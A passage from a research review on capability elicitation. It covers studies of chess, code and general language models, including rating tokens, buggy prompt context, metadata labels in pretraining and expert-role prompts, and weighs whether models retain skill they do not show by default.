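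This is probably the clearest example of the default and retention claims both holding in a model trained only to predict text. A cue in the text lowered the quality of the output, and a change that added no chess knowledge restored much of it. The recovered skill was still modest, since even with the direction added, the 16-layer model scored well below the 69.6% it reached from the normal position without it.

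### Telling the model the rating

A more direct method is to include the players' ratings in the training text and then ask for a high one. An early version, *The Chess Transformer* (2020), put the result and both ratings at the start of some of its training games. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search*, with a system called Allie. They trained a 355-million-parameter network on 91 million Lichess games, chosen to include roughly equal numbers from each rating band.

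Two rating tokens precede each game, one for each player. Separate tokens for every possible rating would have left too few games for each, so Allie learns only a weak token $e_{\text{weak}}$, which stands for 500, and a strong token $e_{\text{strong}}$, which stands for 3000. A player rated $k$ gets a blend of the two:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1 - \gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{3000 - k}{2500}$$

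For a rating of 2500, the blend is one-fifth weak and four-fifths strong.

Four versions of Allie and Maia, an older program trained on human games, played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. When Allie matched its rating token to its opponent's rating and sampled moves at temperature 1, it performed at 1134 against players rated around 1100, nearly matching them. Against players rated around 2500, it performed at 2136. This rose to 2260 when the token was set to 2500 and Allie always chose the most probable move. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2260 has an expected score of 20% against one rated 2500.

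The token specified whom the model should imitate, but the model still fell 240 points short. The shortfall therefore came from its limited ability to play like a grandmaster, rather than from a failure to identify that level of play as the target. Players also complained that Allie blundered late in the game.

Allie closed the gap by searching before each move. It looked ahead through about 50 possible continuations on average, and more in positions where it predicted a human would think longer. It judged the continuations with its own estimate of who would win. This version performed at 2528 against the same class of opponent, although it too had learned only from human games. The network had thus learned enough to support grandmaster play but could not use all of that knowledge in a single step.

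Zhang, Jacob and colleagues cite work by Anian Ruoss and colleagues in which a network trained on an engine's evaluations reached grandmaster level without any search. The difficulty of choosing strong moves in a single step may therefore be specific to networks that imitate people, since the record of a game leaves out the calculation behind the moves.

### What remains when a model plays badly

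When a model imitates a weak player, it may fail to detect that its queen is under attack, or it may detect the attack and still predict a careless move because a weak player would make one. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves from the board position and both players' ratings.

Maia-2 has eleven rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, which all use the same network parameters. The researchers always gave both players the same setting. They collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. A blunder is a move that cuts the chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move.

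They then wrote rules that label any position with 172 yes-or-no concepts. Most concern whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks (one piece attacking two or more valuable ones), pins, and danger to the king. For each concept and setting, they trained a probe on Maia-2's activations, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept so that guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy at every setting. Those trained at the highest setting still scored about 93% on activations from the lowest.

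That is less surprising than it sounds, because Maia-2 receives the whole board at every rating setting, and part of the network processes the board before the rating has any effect. Predicting a weak player's mistakes also requires some record of what is under attack. It is not yet known whether the activations at a low rating setting contain enough information to choose the best move.

In one test, Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features. They picked out the features most closely associated with each concept and amplified them while Maia-2 chose its move. In the other, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They did this separately for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. The training target was always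 the best move, which Maia-2 already finds at its highest setting. The table shows how often Maia-2 chose the best move in positions not used in training.

| Rating setting | Unchanged | Features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
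| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features raised accuracy in the lowest band only to 16.3%, so the disturbance itself does not explain the gain. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0% in the lowest band, so most of the improvement did not depend on training with low-setting activations. An output layer can only reweight information it receives from the rest of the network, so the activations that led to blunders must have contained most of the information needed to avoid them.

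The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of positions. By design, the lowest setting gets every one wrong and the highest gets every one right. In a random sample of positions, the gap would be much smaller. The lowest band covers two settings, so the original 14.4% comes entirely from the second, 1100 to 1199. Because the training targets were the highest setting's choices, the experiment could recover that setting's skill at lower settings but could not uncover any skill beyond it.

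Another difficulty is that the retrained layers were narrow. On positions about other concepts, they did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that they had not just trained a stronger general player. But each layer also came with a hint, because in every position used to train or test it, the best move dealt with that layer's own concept, for example by capturing a poorly defended knight on e5. A layer that learned to favour captures on e5 would do well on such a test without distinguishing good captures from bad ones. Amplifying features involves a similar hint, because someone must first decide which concept matters. A coach who tells a novice to look at the queen gives the same kind of help, and the novice may still overlook the queen in the next game.

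There is strong evidence that low rating settings retain information about threats, but weaker evidence that they retain the ability to decide which threat matters, which is a large part of chess skill. The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, not plans several moves long, and Allie needed to look ahead to match grandmasters. Maia-2 receives ratings explicitly, unlike a language model that has to infer the author's level from a text, and Jiao and colleagues say their results do not show that language models use the same mechanism.

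### General-purpose language models

All of these models were trained on chess specifically to play or predict it. Chess games are only a small part of the huge collection of text used to train a general-purpose model, which makes such a model a closer but much less controlled test of the two claims.

In 2023, videos of ChatGPT making illegal chess moves were popular. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a blog post from that year, argued that these videos were misleading, since ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt. According to a note added later, the post is out of date because people found that another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played far better. Users give that model a text to continue instead of a conversation, but its name suggests that OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so it was probably not a pure base model.

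In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher (2023) tested such claims systematically on a budget of 100 dollars. He prompted gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct with the beginning of a game file, and the model had to supply the moves. The file's headers described a world championship match between Magnus Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. Chat models responded to this prompt with explanations, so he told them they were a top grandmaster and sent them the moves as messages. The table covers games against Stockfish, and its ratings count any game with an illegal move as a loss.

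| Model | Type | Games with an illegal move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Text completion | 70 of 439 | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | Text completion | 51 of 52 | – |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 30 of 94 | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 28 of 30 | – |

Acher estimates the Elo rating of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1750, plus or minus 50. The model made an illegal move in 70 games, or 16% of the total, but that figure makes its play look worse than it was. In 49 of those games the "move" was "1-0", the notation for a White win, which can be read as a resignation because the model was nearly always playing Black in a bad position. Only 0.3% of all its moves were illegal, and some of its games lasted well over 100 moves.

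Like ChessFormer, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played better at a lower temperature. With illegal moves counted as losses, its rating was 1742 at temperature 0 and 1519 at temperature 0.8. The players it learned from evidently made many errors that they did not have in common.

Acher also tried different headers and found no effect. The model played at a rating of 1752, and he concluded that there were no magic headers. But the new headers also described an elite game, between players rated 2737 and 2612 with names borrowed from well-known grandmasters, so an inferred level of play would have barely changed. Headers for a club game between two players rated 1000 would have been a better test of the default claim, because the model's rating should have dropped by hundreds of points if it inferred the level of play from the headers.

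The results show a limit to what a strong cue can achieve. The headers specified a rating of around 2800, but the model played about 1000 points below that. Allie also fell short of its rating token, but by a much smaller margin.

Acher describes the chat models' poor results as the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at a well-defined problem. His comparison is suggestive, but the chat models also received a different prompt, and he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the models' training data differed. The text-completion format was not enough by itself, since text-davinci-003 also completes text and could hardly finish a game.

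### The 1800 filter

The training data matter a great deal here. According to an appendix to *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in standard notation, but only games by players rated 1800 or higher. Selecting games by rating is common in chess research. *The Chess Transformer* took part of its data from players rated above 2000, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) balanced its games across ratings from 800 to 3000. Users of a general-purpose model, however, rarely learn that its developers have removed the weaker sources.

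*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does not quite support the conclusion that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at 1750 because it had learned from players above 1800. According to a footnote, the paper's models share GPT-4's pretraining data but do not include GPT-3.5. It is unknown whether the same filter on player ratings applied to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

If the filter applied, the model's chess files contained hardly any middling play to imitate. Its rating of 1750 would then be slightly below its weakest selected sources, even at a low temperature and with a world champion's name in the headers. If a general-purpose model writes at the typical level of its sources, it should have played better than that, unless it had not learned to do what they did. If the filter did not apply, the training text probably contained a great many games by ordinary online players, most of them rated below 1750.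 The model would then have outperformed its typical source, as one would expect from a vote, and the headers might also have helped. Acher's figure is compatible with both accounts, so it cannot support or refute the claim that a general-purpose model writes at its sources' typical level.

GPT-4 played at around 1300, even though the filter meant its data included strong games and the prompt assigned it the role of a grandmaster. Either post-training had damaged its chess ability, or the chat format was a poor way to elicit it.

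Later experiments suggest that the format is at least part of the answer. In a blog entry titled *21st November 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summarised tests in which two changes to the prompt greatly improved a model's play. One added just three examples of a position and a valid reply, and the other had the model repeat all the previous moves before giving its own. Three examples can hardly teach chess, so the model must already have had most of the skill. Willison wrote at the time that no company other than OpenAI had produced a model with any talent for chess, and he thought the 1800 filter explained why.

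### Reasoning models

Results improved in 2025 with reasoning models, which developers train to write out long intermediate work before they answer. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues built LLM CHESS, a test in which more than 50 models played an opponent that chose its moves at random, and some also played an engine of adjustable strength. In a September 2025 update to *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin reported that the latest models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average chess.com player. He called this a new chapter because earlier models had done much worse.

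It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether this kind of improvement comes from elicitation or teaching. Writing out possible continuations gives a model something like the search that raised Allie's rating from 2136 to 2528, which would be a way of using what it had already learned. But developers also train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers, which can teach new skills, and newer models may have seen more chess during pretraining. It would help to know whether a base model from the same family also plays better than its predecessors when given a game file to continue.

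## Experiments that change the quality signals around a text

Code is the ordinary kind of writing most like chess, because a computer can check a program by running it on test cases. Researchers can therefore change the signs of quality around a programming task and measure whether the model's code gets better or worse. Some put good or bad code in the prompt. Others add quality labels to the training text, as Allie's developers did with chess ratings, and later prompt the model with the best label.

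### Buggy examples in the prompt

An early experiment with bad code in the prompt used Codex, a family of OpenAI models with up to 12 billion parameters. Chen, Tworek and colleagues made Codex by training GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). They still trained it to predict the next token, not to follow instructions, so it behaved much like a base model.

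The tasks came from HumanEval, a set of 164 short problems that Chen and colleagues wrote by hand. Each problem gives the name of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A solution counts as correct if it passes all the tests for that problem.

For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug. For example, one function should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but a one-letter error makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence. They then gave Codex 158 problems under three conditions: after three correct solutions to other problems, after three buggy ones, and with no examples.

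Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones. The bugs were in other functions that were already finished, so the model could still have written a correct function next, and it was evidently able to write better code than it did. The gap grew with model size. In some prompts, an added instruction to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped a little but did not remove the effect.

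The mixture formula predicts most of this. Buggy solutions suggest a careless author, so a model that continues the document in character will write buggy code too. The instruction is much weaker evidence about the author, because careless programmers also want correct code.

Codex also wrote significantly worse code with no examples than it was capable of writing. This bears more directly on the default claim, since nothing in the prompt suggested a poor programmer. But the three correct examples may have helped partly because they showed what a complete answer looks like, whatever they implied about the author.

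Codex might have written worse code after the buggy prompts because they looked like nothing in its training data, rather than because it was imitating them. Chen and colleagues reply that GitHub contains plenty of poor code and that they chose common bugs, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a single character. Code with these bugs usually runs without an error but gives the wrong answer.

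The reply deals well with the individual bugs but less well with the way the prompts combine them. Three tidy exercises in a row, each with a clear description and a wrong solution, may be rare even on GitHub. A useful control would show Codex examples that are just as unusual but correct. If those lowered its score as much, unusualness would be the better explanation.

The gap may grow with model size because larger models are better at inferring that the author is careless. But it would also grow if every model responded to the bugs equally strongly, because larger models solve more problems to begin with. If buggy examples always reduced a model's successes by a fifth, a model that solves 10% of the problems would drop by 2 percentage points, and one that solves 30% would drop by 6.

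### A bug inside the unfinished function

The effect is much larger when the bug is in the function the model has to complete. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to HumanEval problems and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus. They kept only the changes that made the program fail a test, cut off the solution somewhere after the altered line and asked a model to finish it. They call the resulting 1,896 test cases buggy-HumanEval.

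The table shows pass@1 (success on a single try) for two sizes each of the code models CodeGen and InCoder.

| Start of the function | CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 2B | InCoder 1B | InCoder 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43.0% | 54.9% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| Missing | 4.7% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| One operator reversed | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A single wrong character thus did more harm than removing the partial solution. This test can't separate the effect of the models imitating a bad programmer from the effect of their failing to repair the error.

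In one of the problems, a function adds up a list of deposits and withdrawals and reports whether the balance ever falls below zero. The altered version subtracts each amount instead of adding it. The usual ending, which checks for a negative balance, would now report that a customer who deposited 1 and then 2 was overdrawn. A skilled programmer would fix the earlier line, but the model cannot change it. To get the right answer, the model has to detect that the signs are reversed and compensate in later lines. Some of the altered programs may have no reasonable continuation.

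Dinh and colleagues read a sample of failures from the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen. In 90% of them, the model's common completions were the same after the buggy code as after the correct code. This is close to the opposite of imitating a careless author, since the model kept writing what would have been right without the bug. In the remaining cases, its output changed but was still wrong.

The researchers also built a more realistic test, buggy-FixEval, from pairs of programming contest entries. Each pair has a rejected entry and a later accepted one by the same person, and their first halves differ by at most 20 characters. Pass@1 was 24.1–37.8% when the models continued the accepted version and 1.2–4.3% when they continued the rejected one. Because the two versions have the same author and nearly the same text, they should give nearly the same evidence of the programmer's skill, so most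 of the drop probably comes from the bug itself.

There is some evidence that language models can detect these bugs without acting on them. Dinh and colleagues looked for tokens to which a model assigned a much lower probability than to its first choice, and treated the line with the largest difference as the suspect. They had InCoder rewrite that line before CodeGen finished the function. On buggy-HumanEval, this raised the larger CodeGen's pass@1 from 3.1% to 24.9%. On the real contest bugs, however, pass@1 reached only 7.2%, slightly less than the 8.6% the model achieved with most of the partial solution removed.

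### Bugs that a model met in training

Both of these experiments control what is in the prompt. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether a model is more likely to write a particular bug if that bug was in its training data. They used 16,899 pairs of single-statement bugs and their fixes from open-source Java projects. They mainly tested three sizes of StarCoder2, whose training data is public, and added two other base models trained on the same collection of code.

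A search of the collection for the buggy and fixed versions in each pair, along with some of the surrounding code, found neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, both for 13% and only the bug for 7%. Fixes were therefore more common than bugs in the training data.

The models nonetheless wrote the bug much more often than the fix. For each pair, the researchers gave a model the preceding lines and drew five completions at a temperature of 0.8. Bugs outnumbered fixes in every group, and the gap was widest where the training data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the training data raised the number of fixes just slightly.

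These results show that a model can readily reproduce a human mistake in a context where a human made it. They do not show how often models write bugs in general, or that models write worse code than their sources, because the pairs come only from places where a programmer wrote a bug and somebody later corrected it. If programmers get a certain kind of statement right 95% of the time, the dataset leaves out those successes and includes cases from the other 5%, along with the preceding lines, which may already be leading towards the mistake.

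Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the tokens of each version. Which version the models favoured depended heavily on how the researchers combined those probabilities. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B favoured the fix.

| Found in the training data | Fix has the higher minimum token probability | Fix has the higher average token probability |
|---|---|---|
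| Only the fix | 68% | 60% |
| Only the bug | 78% | 38% |
| Both | 73% | 49% |
| Neither | 76% | 54% |

The average follows exposure, as expected of a model that repeats what it has read. The minimum favours the fix in every group, and the researchers conclude that the model "knows" the fix should be more probable even though it often writes the bug. If they are right, this would be good evidence for the retention claim.

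That reading seems too strong. The probability of writing a whole statement is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the lowest one alone does not determine how likely the statement is. If the two tokens of a fix each have a probability of 0.5, the model writes the fix 25% of the time. If the two tokens of the bug have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the model writes the bug 36% of the time, even though its lowest token probability is below that of the fix.

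The minimum also depends on length, because a longer statement has more chances to include an unlikely token. The fix was the longer version in 59% of the pairs where the model had seen only the fix, but in 48% of those where it had seen only the bug. This may partly explain the odd result that the minimum favoured the fix more often when the model had never seen it. A safer conclusion is that bugs often contain a token to which the model assigns a low probability, which also allowed Dinh and colleagues to find faulty lines.

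The models consistently preferred the fix when the bug was a wrong operator, but when it was a wrong number, their preference tended to shift towards whichever version they had seen. A model can often work out from the surrounding code whether two values should be added or subtracted, but the right number may depend on facts about the project that only its programmers know.

### Wrong answers in a conversation

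Bad context still lowers the accuracy of post-trained models, which most people now use to write code. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each on 50 programming problems that it had failed on its first attempt. They compared each model's accuracy on new attempts with and without a wrong solution in the conversation. Accuracy fell by 36% on average when the wrong solution appeared as the assistant's own answer in the previous five turns, and by 45% when it appeared as the user's suggestion.

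Problems that a model has already failed are likely to be hard for it, so these figures may not apply to easier ones. But accuracy fell by a similar amount on 43 problems about shapes and their intersections, which the researchers had not chosen for their difficulty. A wrong answer from the user lowered accuracy by 39% on average, and wrong answers in earlier turns lowered it by 37%.

In the Codex experiment, the prompts contained bad solutions to other problems, whereas these prompts contained a wrong answer to the same question the model had to answer. A model could copy that answer without inferring anything about its author's skill. Post-training may also have taught the model to agree with users.

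Multiple-choice questions help to separate copying from a general drop in skill. Nam and colleagues gave seven smaller post-trained models graduate-level science questions with four options, after earlier turns in which the assistant had chosen a wrong option at random. If the models were only imitating a weak student, their mistakes should have been spread over the three wrong options, with about a third matching the planted one. After two such turns, between 45% and 87% of the mistakes matched it, depending on the model. After ten, the range was 75% to 99%, which suggests that copying accounts for much of the drop in accuracy.

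Even a correct example can lower the quality of a model's code in ways that tests do not catch. One problem in the study has only six possible inputs, the orderings of the letters a, b and c. Claude's original solution counted how many letters were out of place. The researchers then showed it a correct but cruder program that listed all six inputs with their answers, and Claude copied it exactly.

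Training can recover at least some of the lost accuracy. Nam and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma-2-2B, on school science questions and rewarded it for correct answers. This raised its accuracy when users suggested wrong answers from 57% to 68%. Including wrong suggestions in the training prompts raised it to 87%. Both versions trained on the same questions, so the further gain came from learning to resist the suggestions rather than from learning more science.

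### A prefix that promises correct code

Bad code in a prompt can make a model's output worse, and stating that the code to come is correct may improve it. *StarCoder* (2023) tested this on the open code model of the same name, which has 15.5 billion parameters. A prefix before each HumanEval problem gave the name of a solution file and a comment stating that the correct implementation followed. Pass@1 rose from 33.6% to 40.8%, a gain of about 12 problems out of 164.

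The file name was a cue that had also appeared in the model's training data. The developers had put the project's name, the file's name and the project's number of stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in front of the code. They grouped the star counts into five bands, from zero to over a thousand. They added each of the three labels to a random 20% of the files, so that the model would also work without them.

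Two other results count against the idea that the prefix made StarCoder imitate better programmers. The prefix had no real effect on StarCoderBase, which the developers trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python to make StarCoder. If the prefix worked by identifying a skilled author, it should have helped both models, because StarCoderBase had learned the same kinds of label and was only slightly weaker, at 30.4%. The prefix also lowered CodeGen's score.

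A more ordinary explanation could account for at least part of the gain. In some of its original failures, StarCoder left the function body as an empty placeholder, as a teacher might when preparing an exercise. A file of solutions is less likely to contain empty functions, so the prefix may have indicated the kind of document, with little effect on how skilled the author seemed. This is still elicitation, since a short comment cannot teach programming, but it is weak support for the claim that models capable of expert work produce worse work by default.

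### Labels and faster learning

Labels can be more reliable cues than a comment in a prompt if developers attach them to training documents based on something they know about each one. The method goes back to CTRL, a 2019 model by Nitish Keskar and colleagues, in which a control sequence before the text determined its style. Chen and colleagues proposed applying it to code by labeling training examples by quality and then asking the trained model for the best code.

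Labels might help a model learn more from the same text, even if nobody uses the labels afterwards. They might also let users request better output. Most of the evidence concerns the first effect, but only evidence about the second would test the default claim.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed that marking credible documents can speed up learning. They used synthetic data to control which documents contained useful knowledge and which were junk. Junk in the training data reduced the useful knowledge that a model acquired, but the reduction was much smaller when they put a special token in front of the credible documents. The token presumably helped the model use its limited parameters for the useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that web addresses could serve the same purpose in ordinary training data.

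Gao, Wettig and colleagues tested the suggestion on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). Their method, MeCo, puts the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses text without these names so that the model can also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% across ten tests of knowledge and common sense. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so MeCo reached that score with a third less data.

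Replacing each address with a meaningless code preserved the benefit, so the addresses did not have to be readable. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly help the model group documents by source. If documents from one source carry the same label, the model can learn what they have in common without being told that, for example, an encyclopedia is more reliable than a message board.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports less uniform results. Fan and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and compared several kinds of label. Full web addresses helped, and a model trained with them needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's average score when the test prompts contained five worked examples. Quality scores, which rated each page's educational value from 0 to 5, gave no clear benefit. Labels for topic and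 format gave none either, although Gao and colleagues had found that topic labels worked. Fan and colleagues also ran MeCo and got the same average score as ordinary training, 46.7%. They suggest that differences in data, models and test software may explain the disagreement.

An explicit quality score helped less than a web address, possibly because a classifier had assigned the scores by reading the pages, so a score contained little that the model could not work out from the page. An address can supply information that is not in the text. The training collection, FineWeb-Edu, was also a selection of high-quality pages, so it contained fewer bad pages to identify. Quality labels might be more useful on unfiltered text.

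Labels can also make results worse. In experiments by Higuchi and colleagues, summarised by Fan and colleagues, labelled training helped only when the later prompt was long enough to reveal what kind of text it was, and could hurt when the prompt was short. A model that always has a label gets less practice at inferring the source from the text. Fan and colleagues' own results fit this pattern. Training with addresses raised the average score by 1.1 points when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when it had none. Gao and colleagues also found that a model whose training text always included addresses did much worse without them, scoring 28.8% on one set of science questions, compared with 42.7% for the ordinary model.

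### Requesting the good label

Both groups also tested whether a model gives better answers when the prompt contains a good label. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, without trying alternatives. Fan and colleagues chose labels by hand to match each test, and for the quality scores they requested a 5. The table gives average scores with five worked examples in the prompt. The two studies used different tests, so their scores are not comparable.

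| Study | Label used in training | Ordinary model | Labelled model, no request | Labelled model, good label requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Website name | 55.7% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Fan and colleagues | Full web address | 46.7% | 47.8% | 48.3% |
| Fan and colleagues | Topic and format | 46.7% | 46.7% | 47.5% |
| Fan and colleagues | Quality score | 46.7% | 46.6% | 47.0% |

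All the gains are below one percentage point, and asking for the highest quality helped less than asking for the right topic and format. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 questions for each of their ten tests, too few to clearly distinguish a half-point gain from chance. If these models have expert knowledge that they do not show by default, a good label draws out very little of it under these conditions.

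Web addresses made more difference when the prompt had no worked examples. Gao and colleagues compared the address of a trivia website, www.factmonster.com, with that of a message board known for offensive content, boards.4chan.org. On a test of common sense, their model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the message board's and 60.9% with the trivia site's. On three other tests, the trivia site's address raised the score by between 1.1 and 4.0 points, and the message board's lowered it by between 0.6 and 2.9. Worked examples probably supply much of the same information as an address, which would explain why the gain was so small when the prompt already had five examples.

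On the test of common sense, this model's default answers were closer to those it produced for the message board than to those it produced for the trivia site. On the easier of two science tests, they were closer to those for the trivia site, so there is no sign of a single default level of quality. Besides differing from a message board in accuracy, a trivia site contains many short factual questions with answers, so some of the gain may come from identifying the right kind of document, as with StarCoder's prefix.

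Labels seem to affect the character of a text more than its accuracy. When Gao and colleagues let their model write freely, giving it a Wikipedia address made its output several times less toxic than ordinary generation. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had already used control sequences to avoid harmful content in their 2023 work on pretraining with human preferences. But a model can write politely without knowing any more, so these results concern which persona the model adopts rather than how skilled that persona is.

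Fan and colleagues also tried to exaggerate a label's influence. A language model calculates a score for every possible next token and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $s_{\text{free}}$ be a token's score without a label and $s_{\text{label}}$ its score with one. The program then samples from

$$s = s_{\text{free}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{label}} - s_{\text{free}})$$

At $\gamma = 1$, this is the same as adding the label to the prompt. The researchers mostly used $\gamma = 1.5$. If a label doubles the odds of one word against another, this setting multiplies them by about 2.8. They found that topic and format labels steered text effectively this way, even though those labels had not sped up training. With a quality label, the method would amplify whatever the model associates with a high score. For FineWeb-Edu scores, that means the features of an educational web page, which an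 expert's work may or may not share.

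## Trials of prompts that assign an expert role

An expert-role prompt such as "You are a physicist" contains no physics, so if it reliably improves a model's answers, the model must already have been capable of better ones. This makes the prompt an attractive test of the retention claim. Its effect depends heavily on what researchers compare it with and how they judge the answers. They have also tested such prompts almost entirely on post-trained models, so the results are only indirect evidence about what a base model does by default.

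### The results that made role prompts popular

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested roles on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers mainly used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model. After each question, they asked the model which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high school computer science expert. They took whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

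One study compared prompts that assigned the model the role of an expert in the exact subject, an expert in a related subject, an expert in an unrelated field, or a neutral person such as an "average student". In all four broad fields of MMLU, the exact expert scored highest and the related experts beat the unrelated ones. With ChatGPT, the three kinds of expert finished in the same order, but the neutral roles did about as well as the related experts.

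The comparison did not include a prompt without a role, so it does not show whether adding an expert role improves accuracy. For example, a model might answer 60% of chemistry questions correctly without a role, 60% when told it is a chemist, and 55% when told it is a historian.

In another experiment, the researchers asked for 45-word descriptions of 200 kinds of bird and 196 models of car. They removed the names and had an image-recognition model match photographs to the descriptions. When ChatGPT wrote as an expert on the subject (an ornithologist for birds or a car mechanic for cars), its descriptions led to about twice as many correct matches as when it wrote as the other expert. Car descriptions written in the role of a 2-year-old gave an accuracy of about 4%, compared with 54.9% for a 20-year-old. A role can therefore greatly affect how much knowledge a model displays. But again, the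 experiment shows mainly that an unsuitable role makes a model display less knowledge, not that a suitable role improves on an ordinary request.

In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared role prompts with plain ones. For each of 52,000 instructions, GPT-3.5 wrote a biography of an ideal expert, guided by three examples, and then answered the instruction with the biography placed before it. The researchers removed from the answers openings such as "As a physicist", which would have shown the judge which answer came from the role prompt.

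For 500 of the instructions, GPT-4 compared the two answers, presented in random order. It preferred the role-prompted answer 48.5% of the time and the plain one 23% of the time, and presumably rated the rest as equal. The role-prompted answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Xu and colleagues suggest the extra length may reflect thoroughness, but it could also have biased GPT-4's judgments.

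Another prompt was one fixed sentence that told the model to imagine being an expert in the relevant field and to answer as professionally as possible. Answers to this prompt averaged 109 words, about the same as answers with no assigned role. If length is a useful measure, the detail in the biographies mattered more than the claim to expertise.

### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) added the missing control in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They selected 2,410 MMLU questions and 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer"). They tested the prompts on models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

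Across the models, no role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered it. Roles from the question's field beat other roles by only about 0.4 percentage points. This agrees with the ranking Salewski and colleagues found, but the difference is far too small for a user to notice.

Zheng and colleagues could raise accuracy considerably by choosing the best of the 162 roles for each question after seeing which ones had produced the right answer. With so many attempts at a four-option question, some roles might be right by luck, so this gain does not show that each question has a suitable expert. A better test is whether anyone can predict the best role in advance. The researchers tried several methods, including a trained classifier, but most were barely better than picking a role at random, and on the Qwen model they were worse.

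Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to replicate ExpertPrompting on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They checked 750 reasoning problems by hand to exclude faulty questions, which are common in such tests. The role prompt raised accuracy by an average of 1%, with a p-value of .21, meaning that if the prompt had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about a fifth of the time. They call the improvement significant in one sentence, but this must be a slip, because they write in the next that the original effect did not replicate.

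If the 1% is a gain of one percentage point, the result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 2.5 points, which rules out a drastic improvement in accuracy on these problems. But Xu and colleagues measured which answers GPT-4 preferred, not how often the answers were correct. Both results could be right if a role makes answers more appealing without making them more accurate.

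The most thorough test of accuracy, *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, used harder questions. It tested six models from OpenAI and Google on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score 65%, and on 300 ten-option engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt, at temperature 1. The roles included world-class experts in eight fields, a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

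On GPQA Diamond, no expert role significantly improved any model's score, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 percentage points. With dozens of comparisons, this gain could be due to chance, and Basil and colleagues treat it as a quirk of that model.

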